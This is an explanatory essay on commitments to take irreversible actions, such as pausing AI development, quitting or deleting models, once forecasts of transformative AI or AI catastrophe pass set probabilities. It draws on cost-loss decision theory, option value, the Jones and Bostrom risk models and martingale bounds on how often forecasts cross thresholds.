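# Tying irreversible actions to probability thresholds in forecasts of transformative AI

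## What a forecast-triggered commitment is

A forecast-triggered commitment is a promise to take a specific action once a stated forecast passes a stated level. In the debate about artificial intelligence, the forecast is usually the probability that some very capable kind of AI will arrive by a given date, or that it will cause a catastrophe. The promised actions range from quitting a job to halting AI development, and some are irreversible.

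An early example comes from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. In its 2018 charter OpenAI considered what it would do if another project, one it judged safety-conscious and well-intentioned, came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical triggering condition: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Any commitment of this kind needs six parts, and the charter supplies four of them:

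- the event forecast: the other project builds AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work"
- the time window: the next two years
- the trigger threshold, meaning the probability at which the action falls due: anything above 50 percent
- the action: to stop competing and start assisting
- the forecaster: OpenAI names nobody
- the person or body that declares the trigger met: again, nobody

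The choice of forecaster alone can determine whether a commitment is triggered. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent. He had recently raised it from about 15 percent and described his guesses as unstable. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of nearly the same event by the same date at more than 60 percent, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). A company that had promised to act at 50 percent would have to act if it used Clark's forecast but not if it used Greenblatt's.

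The window matters about as much. According to a reading of Greenblatt's views in the newsletter Multiplier, the chance of full automation is roughly 25 percent by September 2028 and 50 percent by March 2031, so a 40 percent threshold would be met for a window ending on the later date but not the earlier one. OpenAI's window, "the next two years," also moves forward each day, so the promise stays in force until the event happens, whereas a promise about "the end of 2028" lapses on a known day.

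Under the charter, whoever declares the trigger met would have to check the probability and also decide whether the rival project deserved help, a judgement to which OpenAI attached no probability.

### The event

Transformative AI is the broadest of the events that people forecast. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which any one of three developments would satisfy:

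- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets the main credit for such a transition
- AI that could do the tasks making up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of human workers
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition

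Karnofsky conceded that the longer version was still far from precise and that neither definition strictly implies the other. The short one defines transformative AI by its effects, and people may not agree that an industrial revolution is happening until it is well under way. That is one reason to act on a forecast of transformative AI instead of waiting to observe it, but it also makes the forecast hard to score.

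AGI is defined by ability, but definitions vary in strictness. OpenAI's requires a system to outperform humans at "most" valuable work. The panel survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superintelligence requires greater ability. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses what human collectives can do across a very broad range of tasks as its standard, which is harder to meet than outperforming any one person.

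An AI catastrophe is a different sort of event again, since it concerns what happens to people rather than what machines can do. Forecasters often give it as a probability of "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that some of them mean human extinction, others mean permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more generally, and many give no date. An undated probability cannot trigger any particular action.

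Two people forecasting the same capability may have different moments in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, separates three stages: the capability first existing, probably inside the company that built it; its use in widespread products; and measurable effects on society. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first and economists the last, so both can be right with dates fifteen years apart. Wording also has a large effect. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers (Grace, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*), the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116.

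So a forecaster's probability can be above a threshold for one event and far below it for another. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' forecasts, was about 2033. In March 2026, Metaculus users gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a 5 percent chance, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). A 10 percent trigger would have gone off long ago if tied to AGI by 2033, but would still be far from going off if tied to extinction from AI.

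Scott Alexander's forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* show how much one person's probability of catastrophe can depend on how the word is defined. He gives a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2034, taking AGI to mean AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Some time after AGI, he expects a "point of no return", past which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20 percent chance that the first AIs past that point will want to. Because the point comes after AGI, multiplying the two figures gives at most a 10 percent chance of reaching it by 2034 with an AI that wants to eliminate humans. He also gives a 30 percent chance that, if humanity survives, something else permanently curtails its potential. Counting that as catastrophe too raises the maximum to roughly 22 percent.

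The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it comes, a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, or about 20 percent overall. Yet the experts on average gave a 35 percent chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher on a scale of technological importance by 2040. I would not rely on the size of the difference, because it compares a figure based on medians with an average, but the higher figure for importance fits Karnofsky's point that AI could transform society without being general.

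Some forecasters prefer narrower milestones because they are easier to recognise. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Over about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That change would have met a trigger set at a 50% chance by the end of 2028, even though the milestone by itself transforms only one profession.

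### Forecasts, capabilities, risk and compute

The probability of a future event is one of several things that can trigger a promised action. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish three others in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

A compute threshold depends on how much computation is used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A capability threshold depends on what a system can do in tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties specific safety measures to specific abilities. People often call this kind of promise an if-then commitment. A risk threshold sets a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than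 one in a billion per flight-hour.

Koessler and colleagues find that training compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger, while risk is what matters but is the hardest to estimate. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them.

OpenAI's sentence belongs to none of the three. Like a risk threshold, it depends on an estimated probability, and it has the same weakness. But a risk threshold normally governs what the company making the estimate does, such as releasing a model, whereas a forecast trigger can require a company to act because of what somebody else is about to build.

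A trigger based on observation also needs someone to judge whether it has been met. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit their assumptions once AI can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks. Greenblatt had already watched AI systems do what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects. But he had also spent an hour or two writing guidance, reminded the systems to keep going, and found the code quality low. Two honest people could disagree about whether that counts as "autonomously complete".

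### Degrees of irreversibility

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be nearly as bad as the harm it was meant to prevent. Most proposed actions fall somewhere between fully reversible and fully irreversible.

A pause in training is relatively easy to reverse. The company keeps its data, staff and half-trained model and can start again, though it cannot recover the lost time or, perhaps, its lead over competitors. A resignation is harder to reverse because the person may find other work in the field but not regain the old post, with whatever access and influence came with it. Spent savings are harder still to recover, because replacing them takes more years of work, which someone near retirement may not have.

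A company that deletes a model's weights, the learned numbers the model needs to run, could train the model again if it kept its code and data. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest training runs at $100 million to $1 billion in early 2026, which is a lot of money but very little compared with the harm a catastrophe would do. The loss comes closer to permanent if the code and data are also deleted, or if the people who understood them leave. A military strike, for instance on a data centre, is the least reversible of these actions, since it may start a war and kill people, and those deaths could not be undone if the forecast were later revised.

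The order is approximate, since a ten-year pause could involve greater losses than a resignation. A single promise can also combine actions that are reversible to different degrees. For example, OpenAI could change its mind and resume competing with a rival, but it could not take back the knowledge it had shared.

### Calibration, false alarms and misses

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Sarma and colleagues explain that nobody can check this for AGI because it is a single event that had not occurred when they wrote. There were no resolved forecasts to score, and a good record on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to a long-term, vague one.

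A commitment can turn out in four ways.

| | The event comes within the window | The event does not come within the window |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger met in time, action taken | Hit | False alarm |
| Trigger not met in time | Miss | Correct inaction |

A false alarm does not prove that the forecaster made a mistake. If a calibrated forecaster's probability is 60 percent whenever the action is triggered, the event will not happen in four cases out of ten, and someone will have resigned or deleted a model for nothing. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

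The table is a simplification, because the action may change the outcome. If a pause prevents the event, the record looks the same as a false alarm. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives probabilities that assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Those are arguably the right probabilities for deciding whether to intervene, since they describe the world without the intervention. But once somebody intervenes, nobody can find out whether the probabilities were correct. Misses can also stay hidden for a time if the company that first develops the capability does not announce it.

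### Why people make such promises

One reason to make such a commitment is distrust of one's later self. A person who means to leave a company "when things get serious", or a company that means to stop, will have a salary, a product or a competitor to think about when that moment comes, and can always find a reason to wait another quarter. Koessler and colleagues make this case for risk thresholds, arguing that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, and that a limit fixed beforehand makes that harder. They also note that a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate. Forecast triggers have the same problem. If the party that must act also supplies the forecast, it can avoid acting without breaking its promise by keeping its estimate below 50 percent.

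The other reason is to tell people in advance what to expect. OpenAI introduced its promise by saying it was worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. A rival that believed OpenAI would step aside and help might feel less pressure to cut corners. Employees and governments could also plan around the promise. Unlike a private resolution, a commitment made for this reason needs a trigger that outsiders can check, and they can't check a forecast if they don't know whose it is.

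Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires". They observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, but no single milestone has caused a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once AI systems reach them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues still want explicit triggers, but these would require decision-makers to reassess their plans, and a reassessment is easy to undo.

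## What probability justifies an action that cannot be undone

OpenAI's charter set its trigger at a better-than-even chance and gave no reason for choosing that level over 20 or 80 percent. Decision theory provides a way to calculate the level from what acting would sacrifice and what it would save. The basic rule comes from weather forecasting, where people decide every day whether a forecast is bad enough to act on.

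### The cost-loss rule

*Predictability and economic value* traces the simple cost-loss model back to Ångström in 1922. The meteorologists Thompson and Brier set out the decision rule in 1955, and Murphy developed it further in the 1970s. Someone faces a possible bad event, such as ice on a road. Protection costs C whether or not the ice comes. Without protection, ice causes a loss L. If the probability of ice is p, going unprotected costs pL on average, so protection is the cheaper choice when C is less than pL. In other words, act when

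p > C / L

If acting costs 20 and averts a loss of 100, the trigger threshold is 20 percent.

Many actions avert only a share r of the loss, which raises the threshold to C / (rL). An action that costs 20 and averts half of a loss of 100 needs a probability above 40 percent. If it averts a fifth or less, it is not worth taking even if the event is certain. A company that halts alone may avert only a small share of the loss, because its competitors may go on to cause most of the harm.

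Doctors use an equivalent rule, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* There are four possible outcomes, since the patient may or may not have the disease and the doctor may or may not treat. *The threshold model revisited* assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and finds the probability of disease, p, at which treating and not treating have the same expected utility. Let H be the harm of treating a healthy patient and B the net benefit of treating a sick one. The expected utilities are equal when (1 − p)H = pB, so the threshold is H / (H + B). In the weather example, H is 20 and B is 80 (the loss averted minus the cost paid), so the threshold is again 20 percent.

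Medical thresholds for treatment vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as an example of a disease that doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. Doctors want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. A proposal to act irreversibly against AI combines both problems, because the action would be harsh and the danger may develop quickly.

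The threshold also depends on which event the probability describes. If a promise is tied to the arrival of transformative AI, the harm depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose that one arrival in four leads to a catastrophe with a loss of 100. The average loss per arrival is then 25, so an action that itself causes a loss of 20 is justified only if the probability of arrival is at least 80 percent. If only one arrival in ten leads to catastrophe, the average loss is 10, and even certainty of arrival would not justify the action.

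A road authority can use the rule every winter night and keep its average costs down. Someone who deletes a model or quits a career does it once, so the costs cannot average out over many similar decisions. For a single decision, the costs and losses have to be expressed as utilities that already reflect how much the person minds a very large loss.

### What waiting is worth

The cost-loss rule assumes a choice between acting now and never acting. But decision-makers can usually wait for more information, and waiting is worth more when the action is irreversible.

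In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A planner who waits can still develop the area later, but cannot restore it once it is developed. If useful information is on its way, development should therefore have to pass a stricter test than a comparison of expected costs and benefits, even for a planner who does not mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait, and should count the value of that chance, called option value, as part of the factory's cost.

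An example shows how large it can be. The probability of a loss of 100 is 30 percent today. Next year, new evidence will move it to 60 percent (with a chance of 0.4) or to 10 percent (with a chance of 0.6). The average of the two is still 30 percent, as it should be for a sound forecast. Acting costs 20 in either year and averts the whole loss. The average costs are:

- never acting: 0.3 × 100 = 30
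- acting now: 20
- waiting, then acting only if the probability rises: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14

Waiting is better than acting now or never acting, even though today's 30 percent is above the 20 percent threshold and acting now is better than never acting. The option value of waiting is 6. All of it comes from the cases in which the probability falls, because the person who waited then accepts an average loss of 10 instead of losing 20 by acting.

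New evidence has this value only if it could change the decision. If next year's probability had been 40 or 25 percent, both above the threshold, the person would have acted either way and gained nothing by waiting.

The example also assumes that the loss cannot occur during the year. Let h be the chance that it occurs before the new evidence arrives, and leave the two later forecasts unchanged. The expected loss from waiting is then 100h + 14(1 − h). This equals 20, the expected loss from acting at once, when h is 6/86, or about 7 percent. If h is higher, it is better to act at once. At the break-even value, the added danger raises today's total probability of the loss from 30 percent to about 35 percent. If the original 30 percent already includes the danger during the year, and the share of the danger that falls in that year is the same whichever way the evidence turns out, the break-even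 value of h is about 9 percent.

Delay can also make the action less effective. Suppose the loss cannot occur during the year, but acting next year would avert only three quarters of it. The average harm from waiting then rises from 14 to 20, which removes the advantage of waiting. For instance, a government that waits for better evidence before restricting AI chips may act after its rivals have already bought them.

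### When inaction is irreversible too

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the main objection to a simple preference for waiting. He accepts that it can be worth paying extra to keep options open, but points out that acting and waiting may each close some off. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and money spent on reducing emissions is hard to recover, so a rule against irreversible steps does not settle what to do about the climate.

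The same is true of AI, where building the technology may be the irreversible step. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, cites a result by Acemoglu and Lensman that it can be optimal to delay adopting a transformative technology if its costs are partly irreversible. Option value is then a reason to delay AI. It is a reason for people who want to stop AI to hold back only if they will still be able to stop it later.

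In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He says the figure is rough and reflects several basic disagreements about AI, which he expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He concludes that AI development should pause now.

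If Irving is right about the evidence, the case for waiting is much weaker. Suppose next year's evidence has only an even chance of arriving, and the forecast otherwise stays at 30 percent. Waiting then saves 3 on average instead of 6, and the break-even chance of a loss during the year falls from 7 percent to 3.6 percent. If no evidence will come, waiting saves nothing, and any danger during the year is a reason to act at once.

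Irving also thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. Spreading his 50 percent evenly gives 5 percent a year over ten years, or 25 percent a year over two. These are rough figures for how fast the chance to prevent the loss might be shrinking. Most of that range is above the 7 percent at which waiting stops being worthwhile in the example, even when next year's evidence is certain to arrive. But the figures depend on his estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent over the same period would get 0.5 to 2.5 percent a year and could reasonably wait, provided they expected to learn something.

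### Whether a pause can be reversed

A temporary pause is a middle option between acting irrevocably and waiting unprotected. In the example, suppose that a one-year pause costs 3 and prevents the loss during that year. The new evidence then arrives, and the person decides as before, at an average cost of 14, for a total of 17. Waiting without a pause costs 18.3 on average if the chance of a loss during the year is 5 percent. The pause therefore has the lowest average cost, provided that someone can lift it.

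Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks there is little risk that people would stop AI and then not start again for an extremely long time (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). If the technology is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people will not forget about it. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. In her view, people who refuse to stop for this reason are accepting huge downsides to prevent their future selves from making the decision.

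In the LessWrong essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by considering investment. The essay attributes AI progress to Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and rapidly growing investment. It argues that because investment depends on momentum and market mood, a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period without funding, and restarting would be difficult. The essay also treats never developing superintelligence as worse than a moderate existential risk.

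The investment argument supports a long delay better than a permanent end. By wolajacy's own account, Moore's law would continue, and each year of better chips would make a restart cheaper. Grace's argument also has a gap, since people who want a technology back may not be able to overturn a ban.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes both problems in a longer list of ways a pause could go wrong. A brief moratorium might become a "de facto permaban", possibly through repeated extensions. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends and becomes more dangerous than if progress had been steady. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and leave people less willing to pause again when it would help, so resuming AI development would not fully restore the option of pausing later.

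Some proposals for a pause state in advance when development would restart. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by one company that ends if others do not follow. Staff would move to safety research and products during the pause instead of losing their jobs. He admits that the company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology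 first.

In this example, whether a pause is better than waiting unprotected depends heavily on the chance that the pause becomes permanent. If a permanent halt is a loss of 20, the same as the irreversible action, the pause is better as long as that chance is below 43 percent. If a permanent halt is a loss of 60, because society forgoes most of what AI could have given it, the limit drops to 3 percent. Even if Grace is right that a restart is likely, someone who thinks a permanent halt would be an enormous loss could still object.

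### Two models of how much risk to accept

Jones and Bostrom have tried to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. A halt makes sense above that level, so their figures can serve as thresholds for triggering one. These thresholds apply to the probability that AI kills everyone, not the probability that transformative AI arrives.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) begins with a model in which each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries some chance of killing everyone. By standard estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Using AI for another year is therefore worthwhile if six times the annual risk is less than 10 percent, meaning the risk must be below about 1.7 percent a year.

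In Jones's model, society should never start running AI if the risk of extinction is 2 percent a year. If the risk is 1 percent, society should run AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with a parameter called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption improves wellbeing by the same amount, and society should run AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction has reached one in three. If gamma is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however much people consume, and society should run AI for only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. Jones describes the 1 and 2 percent risks as "completely made up".

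His second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble when society adopts AI. With gamma at 2, and growth rising from 2 to 10 percent a year, total welfare is 325 units without AI and 341.7 with safe AI. Halting AI therefore loses 16.7 units if it would have been safe and saves 325 if it would have been deadly. The doctors' formula gives 16.7 / (16.7 + 325), or 4.9 percent, which is Jones's cutoff. Even infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, the cutoff is 29 percent. Longer life raises the cutoff more because it adds years of high wellbeing, while extra consumption only brings people closer to the ceiling on wellbeing.

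Jones points out that his model leaves out two things. Safety research might reduce the risk, in which case it may be best to delay. The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse and would want lower cutoffs. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* makes society averse to risks to its total population, and in one version society accepts no extinction risk unless AI makes the population grow faster. The acceptable risk also depends on who decides. In Jones's model, poorer people should be more willing to gamble than richer ones. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that selfish actors should accept a higher risk.

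Bostrom measures the benefit mainly in years of life. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the risk of extinction, launching the superintelligence raises average life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below 97 percent. This is the cost-loss rule again, since halting a safe AI loses 1,360 years per person and halting a deadly one saves 40.

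Bostrom's 97 percent figure comes from comparing launching at once with never launching, and he does not offer it as a recommendation. His later models allow people to wait while safety improves, and in most of them the best delay is a few years or less. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system, so he often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years.

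One of Bostrom's models resembles the example of waiting for evidence. The risk is initially unknown and could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and safety tests give imperfect evidence about it. The best plan is to leave the launch date open, launching early if the tests go well and waiting if the system keeps failing. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

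The main criticism of Bostrom's model is that it counts only people who already exist, so the loss of all future generations does not make extinction any worse. Bostrom advises readers, in a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, not to fixate on the numbers, and says that a full judgement would have to include factors he left out. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The old and the sick also gain more from an early launch than the young, who have more time to wait.

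The 40-year figure is also open to question. Bostrom agrees that the best launch date could be considerably later if ordinary medicine became able to slow ageing, but he gives no probability for that. If people could expect to live 200 more years without superintelligence, the cutoff in his formula would fall from 97 to 86 percent. If they could expect 1,400, the cutoff would be zero, unless superintelligence also made life better.

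The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Model | Assumption changed | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-loss rule | The action averts half the loss instead of all of it | 20% | 40% |
| Jones, 10% growth | Gamma rises from 1.01 to 2 | 35% | 4.9% |
| Jones, 10% growth, gamma 2 | AI also halves the death rate | 4.9% | 29% |
| Jones, infinite consumption, gamma 2 | The future counts for more | 7.1% | 3.1% |
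| Jones, infinite consumption, gamma 2, halved death rate | The future counts for more | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| Bostrom, simplest model | Success brings 60 years of life instead of 1,400 | 97% | 33% |

Giving the future more weight lowers Jones's threshold if AI brings only wealth, because extinction would then destroy more value. If AI also lengthens lives, the threshold rises because all later generations share the benefit.

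Irving's 50 percent is well above Jones's cutoffs for gamma of 2 or 3 at his usual discount rate, even if AI halves the death rate. It is also well below the 97 percent in Bostrom's simplest model. Better forecasts of extinction would not remove the disagreement between Jones and Bostrom, because it comes from their models' different assumptions about life if AI succeeds.

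## How often a sound forecast crosses a threshold

A commitment to act when a forecast reaches 50 percent may take effect years after someone makes it, because forecasts change as news comes in. If the forecast is 20 percent today, probability theory gives an upper limit on the chance that it will ever reach 50 percent, provided that the forecaster makes full use of the evidence available at each moment.

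A sound forecaster cannot expect to raise her forecast. If she expected next month's news to move her from 20 percent to 25 on average, she would already have reason to say 25. Her forecast will still move, perhaps a long way, but the possible rises and falls cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's fortune during a series of fair bets. *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) explains the theorem that the gambler's average gain is zero whatever rule he uses to decide when to stop.

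### The crossing bound

Imagine a contract that pays 100 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, with a price that always equals the forecast. You buy it at 20 and plan to sell if the price ever reaches 50. If it never does, the event has not happened and the contract pays nothing. Let q be the chance that the price reaches 50. You then receive at least 50q on average. Because the bet is fair, you must also receive 20 on average, which is what you paid. So 50q is at most 20, and q is at most 40 percent. For a forecast that starts at p and a threshold c, the general result is

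chance of ever reaching c ≤ p / c

The chance equals this limit if the forecast moves in small steps, so that you sell at exactly 50, and is lower if the forecast jumps past 50. If the forecast always jumps from below 50 to 80 when it crosses the threshold, the chance of crossing is only 25 percent.

When a sound forecast is at 50 percent, the event happens half the time. Out of 100 questions that start at 20 percent and move in small steps, 40 reach 50 percent, and 20 of those are false alarms. Someone who promises, while the forecast is at 20 percent, to give up a career if it reaches 50 therefore has a one-in-five chance of giving it up for an event that never happens. A better forecaster would not change that risk, because the risk comes from setting the threshold at 50 percent.

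The table shows other thresholds for the same starting point, again assuming small steps.

| Trigger threshold | Chance of ever reaching it from 20% | Reached, and the event happens | Reached, but no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 22% | 20% | 2% |

A high threshold catches every event with fewer false alarms, but it may leave too little time to act, which the table doesn't show. A forecast may not reach 90 percent until a week before the event, when a pause or a change of career would achieve little. If the event comes as a surprise, the forecast jumps from 20 to 100 percent on the day and the trigger gives no warning.

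A forecast that has reached 50 percent and moves in small steps also has a five-in-six chance of falling to 40 percent before the question is settled. By the reasoning behind Aldous's formula for counting such falls, it will drop from 50 to 40 an average of two and a half times. Someone who acted irreversibly at 50 percent should therefore expect the forecast to drop below the threshold later, even if the event eventually happens.

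Aldous checked the theory against betting prices for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, in which many commentators thought unusually many candidates had risen and fallen. If every candidate starts below a price b, the expected number who ever reach it is 100/b. As expected, three candidates reached 33 (Mitt Romney, who won, and Rick Perry and Newt Gingrich, who lost) and five reached 20. The theory did less well at lower prices, with nine candidates reaching 16.6 instead of the expected six. One race is a weak test, but it shows that two false alarms out of three at a one-third threshold need no special explanation.

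### Fixed dates and rolling windows

The bound applies to a question about one fixed event, such as whether transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2030. It does not apply to a rolling window, such as the "next two years" in OpenAI's charter, because the question changes every day.

Suppose a forecaster is sure that an event will happen in the next six years. She gives it a 10 percent chance of happening in each of the first two years and 20 percent in each of the other four. As time passes, she learns only whether the event has happened.

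| Years passed without the event | Chance by the end of year four | Chance within the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 56% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

The probability that the event happens by a fixed date falls with each year that it doesn't happen, because less time remains. This isn't a predictable drift, because the chance that the event happens and the probability jumps to 100% balances the falls.

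The rolling probability starts at 20 percent and rises to 50 percent if the first two years pass without the event. The chance of this is 80 percent, twice the 40 percent limit for a fixed-date question that starts at the same probability. The rise requires no news except the passing of time.

Rolling probabilities don't always rise. If the event had the same 10 percent chance every year, the two-year probability would stay at 19 percent and a 50 percent trigger would never go off before the event. Whether the rolling probability rises depends on whether the forecaster expects the danger to grow.

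Suppose a company made a promise like OpenAI's when the probability of AGI within two years was 20 percent. If it expected AGI eventually, and expected to see it coming, it should have expected to have to act on the promise. It could not assume that the chance of this was at most 40 percent.

False alarms also mean something different for a rolling window. At 50 percent, half of the forecast events don't arrive within two years, but some of those arrive in the third or fourth year. In the example all of them do, so someone who resigned at the threshold would at worst have resigned too early, but under a fixed-date promise the event may never come.

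### Forecasts that drift or move too much

Real forecasters don't always use their evidence fully. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether one revision of a forecast helps to predict the next, which should not happen if the forecast is sound. In 50 of 51 tests on economic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, revisions were positively correlated, meaning that each tended to be followed by another in the same direction. The forecasters were adjusting too slowly. Rolling windows do not explain the result, because Nordhaus compared successive forecasts of the same event. A trigger tied to such a forecast goes off late, and readers can partly predict it from earlier revisions. A single revision, such as Kokotajlo's move to an earlier date for the automated coder, is not enough to tell whether a forecaster adjusts too slowly.

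Other forecasters move too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to measure this without knowing what the right forecast would have been. They define two quantities:

- movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in the probability
- uncertainty, which is p(1 − p), so that it is greatest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100

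For a sound forecaster, average movement must equal the average reduction in uncertainty. For example, the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25 percent, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the reduction in uncertainty from 3/16 to zero.

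Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20 percent more than their uncertainty fell. Among people who made many forecasts, each person's excess movement was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of a year. Random reporting errors could explain the excess only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50 percent. The volunteers were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with money at stake might do better.

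Forecasts with excess movement tend to drift back towards 50 percent. A forecast that starts at 20 percent therefore tends to drift upward, and should reach a 50 percent threshold more often than the bound allows. The extra alarms are false, because the event becomes no more common. If forecasts that start at 20 percent reach the threshold half the time, and the event still happens in only 20 percent of cases, at least 60 percent of the alarms are false. Augenblick and Rabin did not count crossings, so we don't know how many extra alarms a 20 percent excess in movement would produce.

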